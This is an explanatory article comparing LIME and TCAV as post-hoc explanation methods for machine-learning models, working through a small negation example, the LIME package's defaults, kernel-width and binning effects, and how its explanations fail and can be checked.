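# LIME and concept-based explanations from a model's activations compared

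## What the two kinds of explanation are

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) are two methods for explaining what a trained machine-learning model does. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning they explain an existing model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that is simple enough to understand directly. Kim and colleagues point out that this can be a burden for anyone who already has a complicated model that works well.

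Suppose a model labels a photograph "zebra" and somebody asks why. LIME explains that one output by giving weights to a few patches of the photograph, which show whether each patch counted towards "zebra" or against it. TCAV measures how a concept, such as stripes, affects the model's output across zebra photographs in general. It might find, for example, that for nine in ten zebra photographs, a small shift in the network's activations towards "striped" raises the output for "zebra".

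### The model as a function

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, a list of numbers such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a number *f*(*x*), usually the probability that the input belongs to some class. With several classes, there is one such function for each.

A neural network computes this function in stages, or layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has fixed, and hands a new list to the next layer. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A layer with *m* units produces *m* of them, so each input corresponds to a point in an *m*-dimensional space, and inputs that the network handles alike tend to lie near each other there. Kim and colleagues cut the network at a layer *l* and write it as two functions, one after the other:

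*x* → *f*ₗ(*x*) → *h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*))

Here *f*ₗ turns the input into the activations of layer *l*, and *h*ₗ,ₖ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class *k*.

A derivative is a rate of change. If raising one number by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the derivative of the output with respect to that number is about 2. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each number the output depends on. It can also be used to calculate how fast the output changes when all the numbers move together in a chosen direction, by multiplying each number's rate by its share of the movement and adding the results.

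Someone with only query access to a model can send it inputs and see its outputs. Someone with internal access can also read its activations, and usually its gradients and weights. Many papers call these situations "black-box" and "white-box". They also call a method "model-agnostic" if it needs only query access, and "model-specific" if it relies on gradients, activations or other internals. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods this way.

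### A weighted list of parts

Ribeiro and colleagues first illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu and then decide whether to act on the prediction.

In their text example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. For one message, LIME's list gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data collection.

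For images, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For a photograph of an acoustic guitar, Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.32 to "electric guitar" and 0.24 to "acoustic guitar". The patches that LIME picked out for the wrong answer showed the fretboard.

LIME gets its weights by querying the model on altered copies of the input and fitting a small linear model, the surrogate, to the outputs. It needs only query access, so it applies to a random forest or a support vector machine as readily as to a neural network. The parts in the list can differ from the numbers the model works with. For example, a text classifier may compute with word embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent words), which would mean nothing to a reader, so the explanation refers only to the presence or absence of whole words. Ribeiro and colleagues also keep the list of weights short,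 since nobody can take in hundreds of them.

Several of these ideas appear in earlier work that the LIME paper surveys. Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from trained networks in 1996. In 2010, Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain single decisions, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained classifications by perturbing inputs. LIME combined imitating a model with staying in the neighbourhood of one input, and expressed the result in parts that a layperson can recognise.

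This kind of result is usually called feature attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, defines attribution narrowly as splitting a single prediction into contributions from individual features. Explanation is a wider category that also includes examples, rules and concepts.

Listing parts of an input cannot explain everything a model does. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

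### A statement about a concept

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for properties like sepia. They criticize attribution on the grounds that a model works on features such as pixel values, while people think in terms like "striped", and the two do not correspond. They describe an interpretation as a translation from one to the other.

The user supplies the concept as a set of examples. To ask about stripes, she gathers photographs of striped things and some random photographs for contrast, and TCAV finds a direction in a layer's activation space that separates the two groups, called the concept activation vector (CAV). The concept doesn't have to be one of the model's classes or be labelled in the training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" class than the other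 concepts they tried. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in which other researchers generated images to excite the network's dumbbell neuron and the images showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

For each input of a class, TCAV computes the conceptual sensitivity, which is the rate at which the class's output changes as the activations move along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that the sensitivity is positive for nine in ten zebra pictures. The score does not measure how large the effect is in any picture.

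Before TCAV, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers to see what information each layer held, and Bau and colleagues (2017) matched units inside vision networks to concepts. Such work could show that a network represents a concept such as stripes. In TCAV, Kim and colleagues added the derivative, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to that representation.

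TCAV was first used on images, but it can also be applied to text. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes a version for IMDB film reviews that compares a "positive adjectives" concept with a neutral one. For sentences with negative sentiment, "positive adjectives" scored low relative to the neutral concept, as expected.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation that matches a reader's expectations is not necessarily accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant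 will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

Better decisions by users also don't show that an explanation describes the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as separate from the other two qualities.

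Some of the best-known results for both methods show only that the explanations are plausible. Kim and colleagues report that "red" mattered for fire engines and note that this agreed with common sense. Ribeiro and colleagues say that the fretboard explanation increases trust in the classifier because it shows the network behaving reasonably. A faithful explanation of a sensible model would agree with common sense, but so would an unfaithful explanation that happens to look sensible. Both groups also tested their methods against known answers, and those results are stronger evidence.

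LIME and TCAV need different tests of faithfulness. LIME's surrogate is itself a small model, so one can compare its outputs with the original model's on inputs near the one being explained. How closely they match is the surrogate's local fidelity. A TCAV score does not predict an output for any input, so its faithfulness has to be tested another way. It makes little sense to expect a yes-or-no answer for either method. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and must lose something, and that the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

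### Three differences at once

LIME and TCAV differ in several ways, including that LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while TCAV also uses its internal activations.

LIME explains a model's output in terms of parts of the input and needs only to query the model. TCAV uses concepts instead, and needs the model's activations and gradients. They also differ in scope, since LIME's explanations are local, each concerning one input, while TCAV's are global, concerning a class or the whole model. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital doctor, who may ask why the model gave one patient a diagnosis or why it gives that diagnosis to a whole set of patients. Answering one question may not answer the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, features that matter globally may not matter for a particular input, and vice versa.

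An explanation method's scope, its need for internal access, and the units it explains by can vary independently. Ribeiro and colleagues extended LIME's scope with submodular pick, which chooses a small, varied set of inputs whose explanations together give a view of the whole model. Integrated gradients scores each pixel of one image by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so it needs internal access but still explains by input parts. Schrouff and colleagues combined it with TCAV to get concept scores for a single input. They call this integrated conceptual sensitivity, and they can average the scores over a class.

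Explanations based on concepts do not require access to a model's internals either. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) presents UnCLE, a framework that extends LIME and similar local methods to concepts. It finds the concepts with separate pre-trained models, then varies the concepts instead of words or patches. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) also measures the effect of concepts for any type of model.

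| Method | Unit of explanation | Access | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | words or patches | query | one input |
| LIME with submodular pick | words | query | whole model, through chosen inputs |
| Integrated gradients | pixels or other input features | internal | one input |
| TCAV | concepts | internal | a class |
| Integrated conceptual sensitivity | concepts | internal | one input or a class |
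| UnCLE applied to LIME | concepts | query | one input |

If an experiment finds that people understand a model better with TCAV than with LIME, the reason may be that concepts are easier to grasp than patches, that activations hold information that queries miss, or that people were asked about a class and only TCAV explains classes. Comparing only these two methods cannot show which of these reasons apply. Kim and colleagues' experiment with human subjects has a milder form of this problem. It compared TCAV with saliency maps, which use gradients to score pixels. Both methods use the model's internals, but they differ in both unit (concepts or pixels) and scope (a class or one input). Comparing LIME with its UnCLE version comes closer to isolating the effect of the unit, because both work from queries and explain one input.

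### A small model to work with

Negation is a good test of both kinds of explanation because the effect of one word depends on another. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is not that bad", which a model classifies as positive. Removing "not" changes the classification to negative.

An invented sentiment model, small enough to work through by hand, has the same feature. Its input is the text "not good film", and its output is a score on which higher means more favourable and 0.5 is neutral. It has one hidden layer with two units:

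- *h*₁ is 1 if "good" is present, and 0 otherwise.
- *h*₂ is 1 if "not" and "good" are both present, and 0 otherwise.

The output is

score = 0.5 + 0.4 *h*₁ − 0.6 *h*₂

For "not good film", both units are 1 and the score is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is mildly unfavourable. Each of the three words can be present or absent, so there are eight possible texts. Someone with query access can obtain only the last column of the table below, while someone with internal access can also obtain the two columns of activations.

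| Words present | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| not, good | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| good, film | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| not, film | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

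## How to produce a LIME explanation

The table of eight texts and scores contains everything LIME needs to explain "not good film". Such a table is impractical for a longer text, since twenty different words give more than a million combinations. LIME therefore runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits its surrogate to the resulting scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, divides the procedure into four stages: making the features, making the altered copies, fitting the surrogate and presenting its weights. Each stage involves choices that can change the explanation of the same output.

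The LIME paper and its first author's Python package differ on some of these choices. The defaults below come from the package's documentation and, for finer details, its source code. They have been stable for years, as the latest release listed on piwheels' *lime* page is version 0.2.0.1 from June 2020.

### What the fit minimises

Let *x* be the input, and let *x*′ be a list of ones, one for each interpretable feature. An altered copy is a list *z*′ of ones and zeros, where a zero means that LIME has switched a feature off, and *z* is the real text, image or table row that the list stands for. The model *f* works on *z*, and the surrogate *g* works on *z*′. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of *x* as

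ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

*G* is a family of simple models, such as linear models or shallow decision trees. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and πₓ sets how much each copy counts. Ω measures how complicated *g* is, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The second term keeps the surrogate simple enough to read.

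In practice Ribeiro and colleagues use only linear surrogates, and for *L* they use a weighted squared loss:

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the sampled copies, each weighted by πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ is the kernel width. Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most *K* non-zero weights and infinite for any other, so the list can have at most *K* entries.

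The weights of a linear surrogate are the explanation, but the surrogate cannot represent one word changing the effect of another. A decision tree that checked for "good" and then for "not" would reproduce the invented sentiment model exactly. The general objective allows such a tree, but Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice between surrogate families to later work.

### Choosing the features

For text, the features are usually words. The package splits a text at every character that cannot belong to a word. By default, it treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and removes them together, which suits a classifier that only counts words. For a model sensitive to word order, the user can make each position a separate feature, so that a word may matter the first time it appears but not the second. The package can also use single characters as features, and Interpreto, another explanation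 library, offers tokens (the pieces of words that language models read) and whole sentences. With sentences there are fewer features to sample and rank, but the explanation cannot identify which word in a sentence mattered.

For images, the features are patches of pixels called superpixels. The LIME package finds them with a segmentation algorithm called quickshift by default, but the user can substitute another. Larger patches are quicker to explain because there are far fewer weights to estimate, but they may group an object with its background.

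Tables need more preparation because a number such as an age has no obvious "off" state. The package divides each numerical column into quartiles, so each weight applies to a statement such as "age is between 27 and 35". Users can also choose deciles, or bins that a small decision tree picks to separate the classes. Binned statements are easy to read and avoid the problem of comparing weights across columns with different scales, but they hide any change in the model's output within a bin. The package's to-do list describes binning as more interpretable but includes finding a better alternative.

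### Altering the input and querying the model

LIME next selects which features to switch off in each copy. For text, the package draws a number between one and the number of distinct words, all equally likely, and deletes that many words at random, so the sample includes copies at every distance from the original. For images, it switches each patch on or off with equal probability. With a hundred patches, almost every copy keeps between 35 and 65 of them, and practically none keeps 90. This gives a balanced comparison for each patch, but the explanation then describes how the model treats half-obscured photographs, which may differ from how it treats photographs like the original.

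The model can only answer queries about real inputs, so each list of ones and zeros has to become one:

- **Text:** The package deletes the words. If positions matter, it puts a placeholder in their place, "UNKWORDZ" unless the user supplies another. Someone explaining a language model that has its own mask symbol would do better to supply that.
- **Images:** Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the missing patches. The package fills each with its own average colour, which is less jarring but barely alters a patch that was nearly uniform to begin with. A patch of clear sky may get a small weight for that reason alone.
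- **Tables:** A zero means that the value falls in a different bin from the original's. The authors' tutorial on nbviewer explains that the package computes the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each numerical column and the frequency of each value in a categorical one. It uses these to draw replacement values, and since a revision that GitHub's *Releases* page records, it has turned bins back into numbers with a truncated normal distribution.

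The tabular version needs a little more than query access to the model, because the package also needs the training data or summary statistics of it. It samples each column separately, which can produce combinations of values that no real case would have.

The model then returns a probability for every copy. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class it explains, using the same copies. The default is 5,000 copies for text and tables and 1,000 for images. Among other libraries, Interpreto defaults to 100 and DEEL-AI's library to 150. A larger sample requires more model queries but reduces the variation between repeated runs.

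### Weighting the copies

The kernel width controls how local the explanation is. With a narrow kernel, the surrogate depends almost entirely on copies that differ from the input in one or two features. A wide kernel gives every copy about the same weight, so the surrogate describes the model's average behaviour over the whole sample.

The effect of a given width depends on how distance is measured. For text and images, the package uses the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros, which here equals 1 − √*s*, where *s* is the share of features still on. The default width is 25 for text and 0.25 for images, but these are equivalent because the text code multiplies the distance by 100. The code then takes the square root of the exponential in the paper's formula, which has the same effect as making σ about 1.4 times the stated width. The resulting weight for both text and images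 is exp(−8(1 − √*s*)²). A copy that keeps nine tenths of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has 0.02.

Because this weight depends on the share of features kept, one width can serve both short and long texts. But Euclidean distance, which the package uses for tables, grows with the size of the input, because it equals √*k* when *k* features are off. The package compensates by setting the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. DEEL-AI's library uses Euclidean distance with a fixed default width of 45, and its documentation warns users to adapt the width to the size of their inputs because otherwise all the weights may be near zero.

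The default width for tables is very large. A row that differs from the original in every column still has a weight of about 0.41, so the explanation is only loosely local. There is no rule for choosing the right width, and according to the documentation for ELI5, another implementation, neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations. The running example below shows how that happens.

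### Selecting features and fitting the weights

Finding the best *K* features exactly would mean trying every set of that size, so Ribeiro and colleagues use an approximation called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. K-Lasso starts with a penalty large enough to make every weight zero, then reduces the penalty so that features enter the model one after another, until there are *K*. It then discards the Lasso's weights, which the penalty has pulled towards zero, and fits new weights for the chosen features by weighted least squares.

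The package offers the Lasso path as an option, but its default depends on *K*. When *K* is six or less, it uses forward selection, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit until it has *K* features. This accounts for the features already chosen, but it needs a new regression for every candidate at every step. When *K* is larger, the package fits one regression to all the features and keeps the *K* with the largest weights, which is faster but can select features that carry the same information. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* page documents the same default for the R version and lists selection with a tree as an additional option.

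The final fit also departs from the paper. The package uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, with a strength of 1. The penalty makes hardly any difference with thousands of normally weighted copies, but it pulls every weight towards zero when the sample is small or the kernel is so narrow that most copies count for almost nothing. With eight equally weighted texts, it would shrink all the weights in the running example by a third.

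| Package default | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | distinct words | quickshift patches | quartile bins and categories |
| Switched-off feature | deleted | average colour of the patch | value drawn from training statistics |
| Copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Stated kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √columns |
| Longest list | 10 | 100,000 (in effect, all) | 10 |

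For images the fit keeps all the patches, and the display function shows five of them unless the user asks for another number.

Besides the weights, the package returns the surrogate's intercept, its output for the original input and its *R*², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. The last two are easy to overlook, but they help show whether the weights mean anything. The package's introductory post gives another check. A random forest gave one newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports a result close to this.

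### "Not good film" in numbers

The sentiment model from the previous section is small enough to query on all eight versions of its text. Suppose first that all eight count equally. Each coefficient is then a difference between two averages. The four texts with "good" have an average score of 0.6 and the four without it have 0.5, so the coefficient of "good" is 0.1. The averages with and without "not" are 0.4 and 0.7, which gives −0.3. "Film" makes no difference. The surrogate is

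score ≈ 0.65 + 0.1 *good* − 0.3 *not*

where *good* and *not* are 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise. For "not good film" it gives 0.45, while the model gives 0.3. Its *R*² is about 0.53, so it misses nearly half of the variation in eight numbers that come from a very simple formula.

The weight of "good" is also misleading for this text. A positive weight implies that deleting "good" would lower the score, but deleting it raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5 because it removes the penalised phrase "not good".

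Now let each deleted word multiply a copy's weight by a factor *e* between 0 and 1 (here *e* is just a label, not the base of natural logarithms). With Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros, this is exactly LIME's exponential kernel, with *e* = exp(−1/σ²). Adding "good" changes the score by −0.2 if "not" is present and by +0.4 if it is absent. Texts that contain "not" carry a share 1/(1 + *e*) of the total weight, and texts without it carry the rest. The coefficient of "good" is the average of the two effects with these shares, which simplifies to

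0.4 − 0.6/(1 + *e*)

The coefficient of "not" is −0.6/(1 + *e*), by the same reasoning.

| *e* | Kernel width σ | "good" | "not" | Surrogate's score for the text | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.08 | −0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.55 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |

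The coefficient of "good" changes sign at *e* = 0.5 and approaches −0.2 as *e* approaches 0. Both signs are correct, because "good" raises the score on average over all eight texts but lowers the score of this one. Someone who sees only "good: 0.1" needs to know the kernel width to tell which effect the number measures.

In this table, a narrow kernel gives a better fit and the right direction for both words, but the table has no sampling error. With a real sample, a narrow kernel gives much weight to only a few copies, which makes the estimates noisier. The narrow surrogate is also inaccurate further from the original text. As *e* approaches 0, its intercept, which is its prediction for an empty text, approaches 1.1, while the model scores that text at 0.5.

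Listing all eight texts simplifies what LIME does, which matters for a text this short. The package's text sampler deletes at least one word from every copy except the original, which it includes only once among 5,000. With the default weights, the expected result is about −0.35 for "not", 0.05 for "good" and 0.10 for "film", a word the model ignores. Because "not" and "good" now appear together almost only in copies that lack "film", the regression attributes the absence of the penalty to "film". If the user asked for a list of two words, forward selection would choose "not" and "film". The surrogate's score for the original would then be 0.5, well above the model's 0.3, although its *R*² would be a fairly high 0.74. In a long document, many copies keep any three given words together, so this distortion fades.

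The package differs from the paper, so a theoretical result about one version may not hold for the other. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that Garreau and von Luxburg first analysed a variant of LIME for tabular data with a linear model, and then a setting very close to the default implementation with trees and other non-linear models. They found both weaknesses and good properties.

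### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, runs the same kind of regression on the same kind of copies but replaces LIME's distance kernel with fixed weights. If there are *d* features and a copy keeps *k* of them, its weight is (*d* − 1) / [C(*d*, *k*) × *k*(*d* − *k*)], where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them counts seventy times as much as one that keeps five. The full input and the empty one get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. With these weights, the regression coefficients are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Each word's coefficient is its average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could add the words. "Good" adds 0.4 if it comes before "not" and −0.2 if it comes after, so its value is 0.1.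 The value of "not" is −0.3, and that of "film" is 0. The equally weighted surrogate has the same coefficients, but the intercept is now 0.5, so the total for "not good film" is exactly 0.3. Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to choose, and its intercept and coefficients always add up to the model's output. It still gives "good" a positive coefficient in a text whose score would rise without it.

### Picking explanations to represent the whole model

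Submodular pick extends LIME to the whole model. Its budget, *B*, is the number of explanations a user is willing to read, and it tries to choose the *B* explanations that together show the most important features.

SP-LIME, which chooses a set of explanations to show the user, first runs LIME on many inputs and puts the results in a table with a row for each input, a column for each feature and the absolute value of the weight in each cell. A feature's overall importance is the square root of its column's sum, so a word that helps to explain many texts counts for more than a word that explains one. The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so an explanation that only repeats words the user has already seen adds nothing to the coverage.

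Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard (NP-hard), so submodular pick adds one input at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is "submodular", which means that an explanation never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller part of that set. This property guarantees that the method reaches at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible coverage, or about 63% (here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718). By default, the package explains 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and returns five of the explanations. At 5,000 copies per input, this takes five million queries to the model.

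Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to review data. Each feature was more common in one class than the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so validation accuracy could not be used to tell which was better. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations it saw, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than the other methods, and its advantage over LIME with randomly chosen inputs was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations. Unlike the simulated user, real people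 may not recognise every bad feature on sight.

Submodular pick works best when the same feature can occur in many inputs, as words do. A patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, so the table's columns would have no meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by a property such as colour, but did not pursue it. Errors in the individual explanations also affect the results. If LIME wrongly gives a feature large weights in many texts, submodular pick will rank that feature as important to the whole model.

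### The 2016 test of faithfulness

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations find the features that a model uses. They took two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and trained sparse logistic regression and decision trees, which are both readable on their own. They limited each model to at most ten words per prediction. They could therefore list the words that mattered for each test review and measure recall, the share of those words that also appeared in a ten-word explanation.

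LIME's recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. One comparison method removes words greedily, starting with the one that contributes most to the prediction. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

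This was good evidence in 2016 that LIME could find the relevant words in a favourable case. The classifiers used few features, those features were the words that LIME switches on and off, and one of the two classifiers was already close to linear. A neural network that combines thousands of numbers has no such list of correct answers to check LIME against, and a high score on the simple models doesn't show that LIME would do as well on the complicated ones it was meant for.

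Recall also doesn't penalize irrelevant words. If a tree used four words to classify a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall ignores the size and sign of the weights too. In the running example, the surrogate with equal weights and the one with *e* = 0.1 both include "not" and "good", so both have perfect recall, even though they give "good" weights of opposite sign.

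## How LIME explanations fail and how to check them

LIME returns a list of weights for any model and any input, and readers cannot tell from the list alone whether it describes the model accurately. Some errors arise because LIME fits its surrogate to a random sample of altered copies of the input, and a larger sample reduces these errors. Others come from the kernel width, the bins, the replacement colour or the choice of features, and remain however large the sample is. Knab and colleagues group the known problems under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and warn that fixing one can worsen another. For instance, a more local explanation may take longer to produce.

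### Random sampling

Two runs of LIME on the same input draw different altered copies of it, so their weights differ. The noise in a weight shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. Suppose two patches of a photograph would have weights of 0.03 and 0.02 with unlimited copies, and the part of the model's output that the surrogate misses varies by about 0.1 from copy to copy. With 100 equally weighted copies, LIME puts the two patches in the wrong order in about 36% of runs. This falls to 13% with 1,000 copies, the package's default for images, and to below 1% with 5,000.

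Rerunning LIME with ten or more random seeds and comparing the top features shows whether an explanation is stable. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, usually ran it 100 times on each example and plotted the spread of every weight. If the spread includes zero, even the weight's sign is uncertain. Fixing the seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate, since the choice of seed is arbitrary.

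If the top features change between runs, people have to add copies until the reruns agree, because theory is little help in choosing the number. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* proves that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. However, the number that the proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of exp(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, which is too large to use in practice.

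Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly, and using more copies doesn't prevent this. For tables, the explanation depends only on which bins the row's values fall into, apart from sampling noise, so two nearly identical rows on opposite sides of a bin edge may get quite different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in 2018. Changing each number in the row by a negligible amount and running LIME again can reveal the problem.

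### The kernel width

The weight of "good" changed sign in the running example as the kernel narrowed, and this also happens with real data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* found that "came" in one document had a negative weight at a kernel width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg saw a similar reversal for one column of a wine dataset.

The model's outputs on the copies don't depend on the kernel, so the user can store them and refit the surrogate at a dozen kernel widths without querying the model again. A feature that keeps its sign and approximate rank at every width is safe to report. If a feature changes sign, its effect probably depends on other features, and it is better to report the weights at two widths than to choose one.

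Results at the narrow end of the sweep need care because few copies have much weight there. Dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights estimates how many equally weighted copies a sample is equivalent to. If LIME switches each patch on or off with equal probability and the kernel halves a copy's weight for every patch removed, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about 120 with 20 patches. With 50 patches they are equivalent to about five, too few to determine 50 coefficients. The package's default image kernel avoids this problem only because it is hardly local. With 100 patches, it gives most copies weights between about 0.34 and 0.67.

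For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory, because the sign changes they found occurred at smaller widths. But as the kernel widens, a column's weight approaches the model's average output over copies in the same bin as the row, minus its average over copies in the other bins. The weight is then stable, but it no longer describes the model's behavior near the row.

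Even a narrow kernel can include distant values, because the tabular version of LIME measures distance by counting the columns whose bin has changed. A value just over a bin edge counts as just as far away as one at the far end of the range. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a regression tree on a two-column function that was flat except for one bump. LIME gave the first column a large weight even for rows far from the bump, because those rows shared the bump's bin in that column. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, and suggest that a distance based on the actual values might reduce them. A user can detect one by slightly changing the heavily weighted column's value in the original row and querying the model. If the output doesn't change, the weight does not describe the model near that row.

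### What the weights mean for a linear model

A linear model makes a good test of LIME because its coefficients show what each feature does. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied linear models using a simplified tabular LIME. They assumed that the data follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every column and put the bin edges at the quantiles of that distribution. They also weighted each copy by its actual distance from the row, whereas the LIME package weights it by how many bins changed.

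In this setting, each weight is approximately proportional to the model's partial derivative for that column, but the constant of proportionality differs between columns. If the model ignores a column, its weight is zero apart from noise. One test model was 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight other columns that it ignored. The two derivatives have the same size, but LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. Comparing the weights would make the first column look nearly three times as important as the second.

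Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second column's weight vanish, although the model had not changed. This happened because a column's weight is the difference in the model's average output between copies inside the row's bin and copies outside it. As the kernel narrows, the centre of the weighted copies moves from the mean of the data towards the row. If the centre reaches the midpoint of the row's bin at some width, the copies inside and outside the bin have the same average value at that width. A linear model then gives both groups the same average output, so the column's weight is zero.

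Garreau and von Luxburg's later analysis uses the package's own distance and allows any bins. For a linear model, a column's weight is then

coefficient × (mean value in the row's bin − average of the mean values in the other bins)

The choice of the number of bins can make the weight zero, but the choice of kernel width cannot, because the width does not appear in this formula. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model's coefficient is 3, and the row's value is 1. With four bins, the row's bin runs from 0 to 5 and has a mean of 2.5, while the other three means average −0.83. The weight is 3 × 3.33 = 10. With five bins, the row's bin runs from −2 to 2, its mean is 0, and the other means also average 0, so the weight is 0. With ten bins, the weight is 3.3.

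Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a ten-column linear model. Increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten weights close to zero. The zeros are correct in the sense that being in the middle bin makes no difference on average compared with being elsewhere, but a reader would conclude that the model ignores the column. The sign of a weight can also mislead. With four bins, a value of −1 in the example above would have a weight of −10 instead of 10, although the model's coefficient is 3 in both cases.

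Repeating a LIME explanation with quartiles, with deciles and without bins shows whether it depends on the choice of bins. Without bins, the weights are closer to ordinary slopes, but the explanation is somewhat harder to read.

The theory also covers images, in Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. The three settings differ in ways that matter for a linear model:

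| | Simplified tabular | Default tabular | Default image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | bins at normal quantiles | any bins | patches |
| Distance | between actual values | number of changed bins | cosine distance between on/off lists |
| Does the width affect the weights? | yes | no | no |
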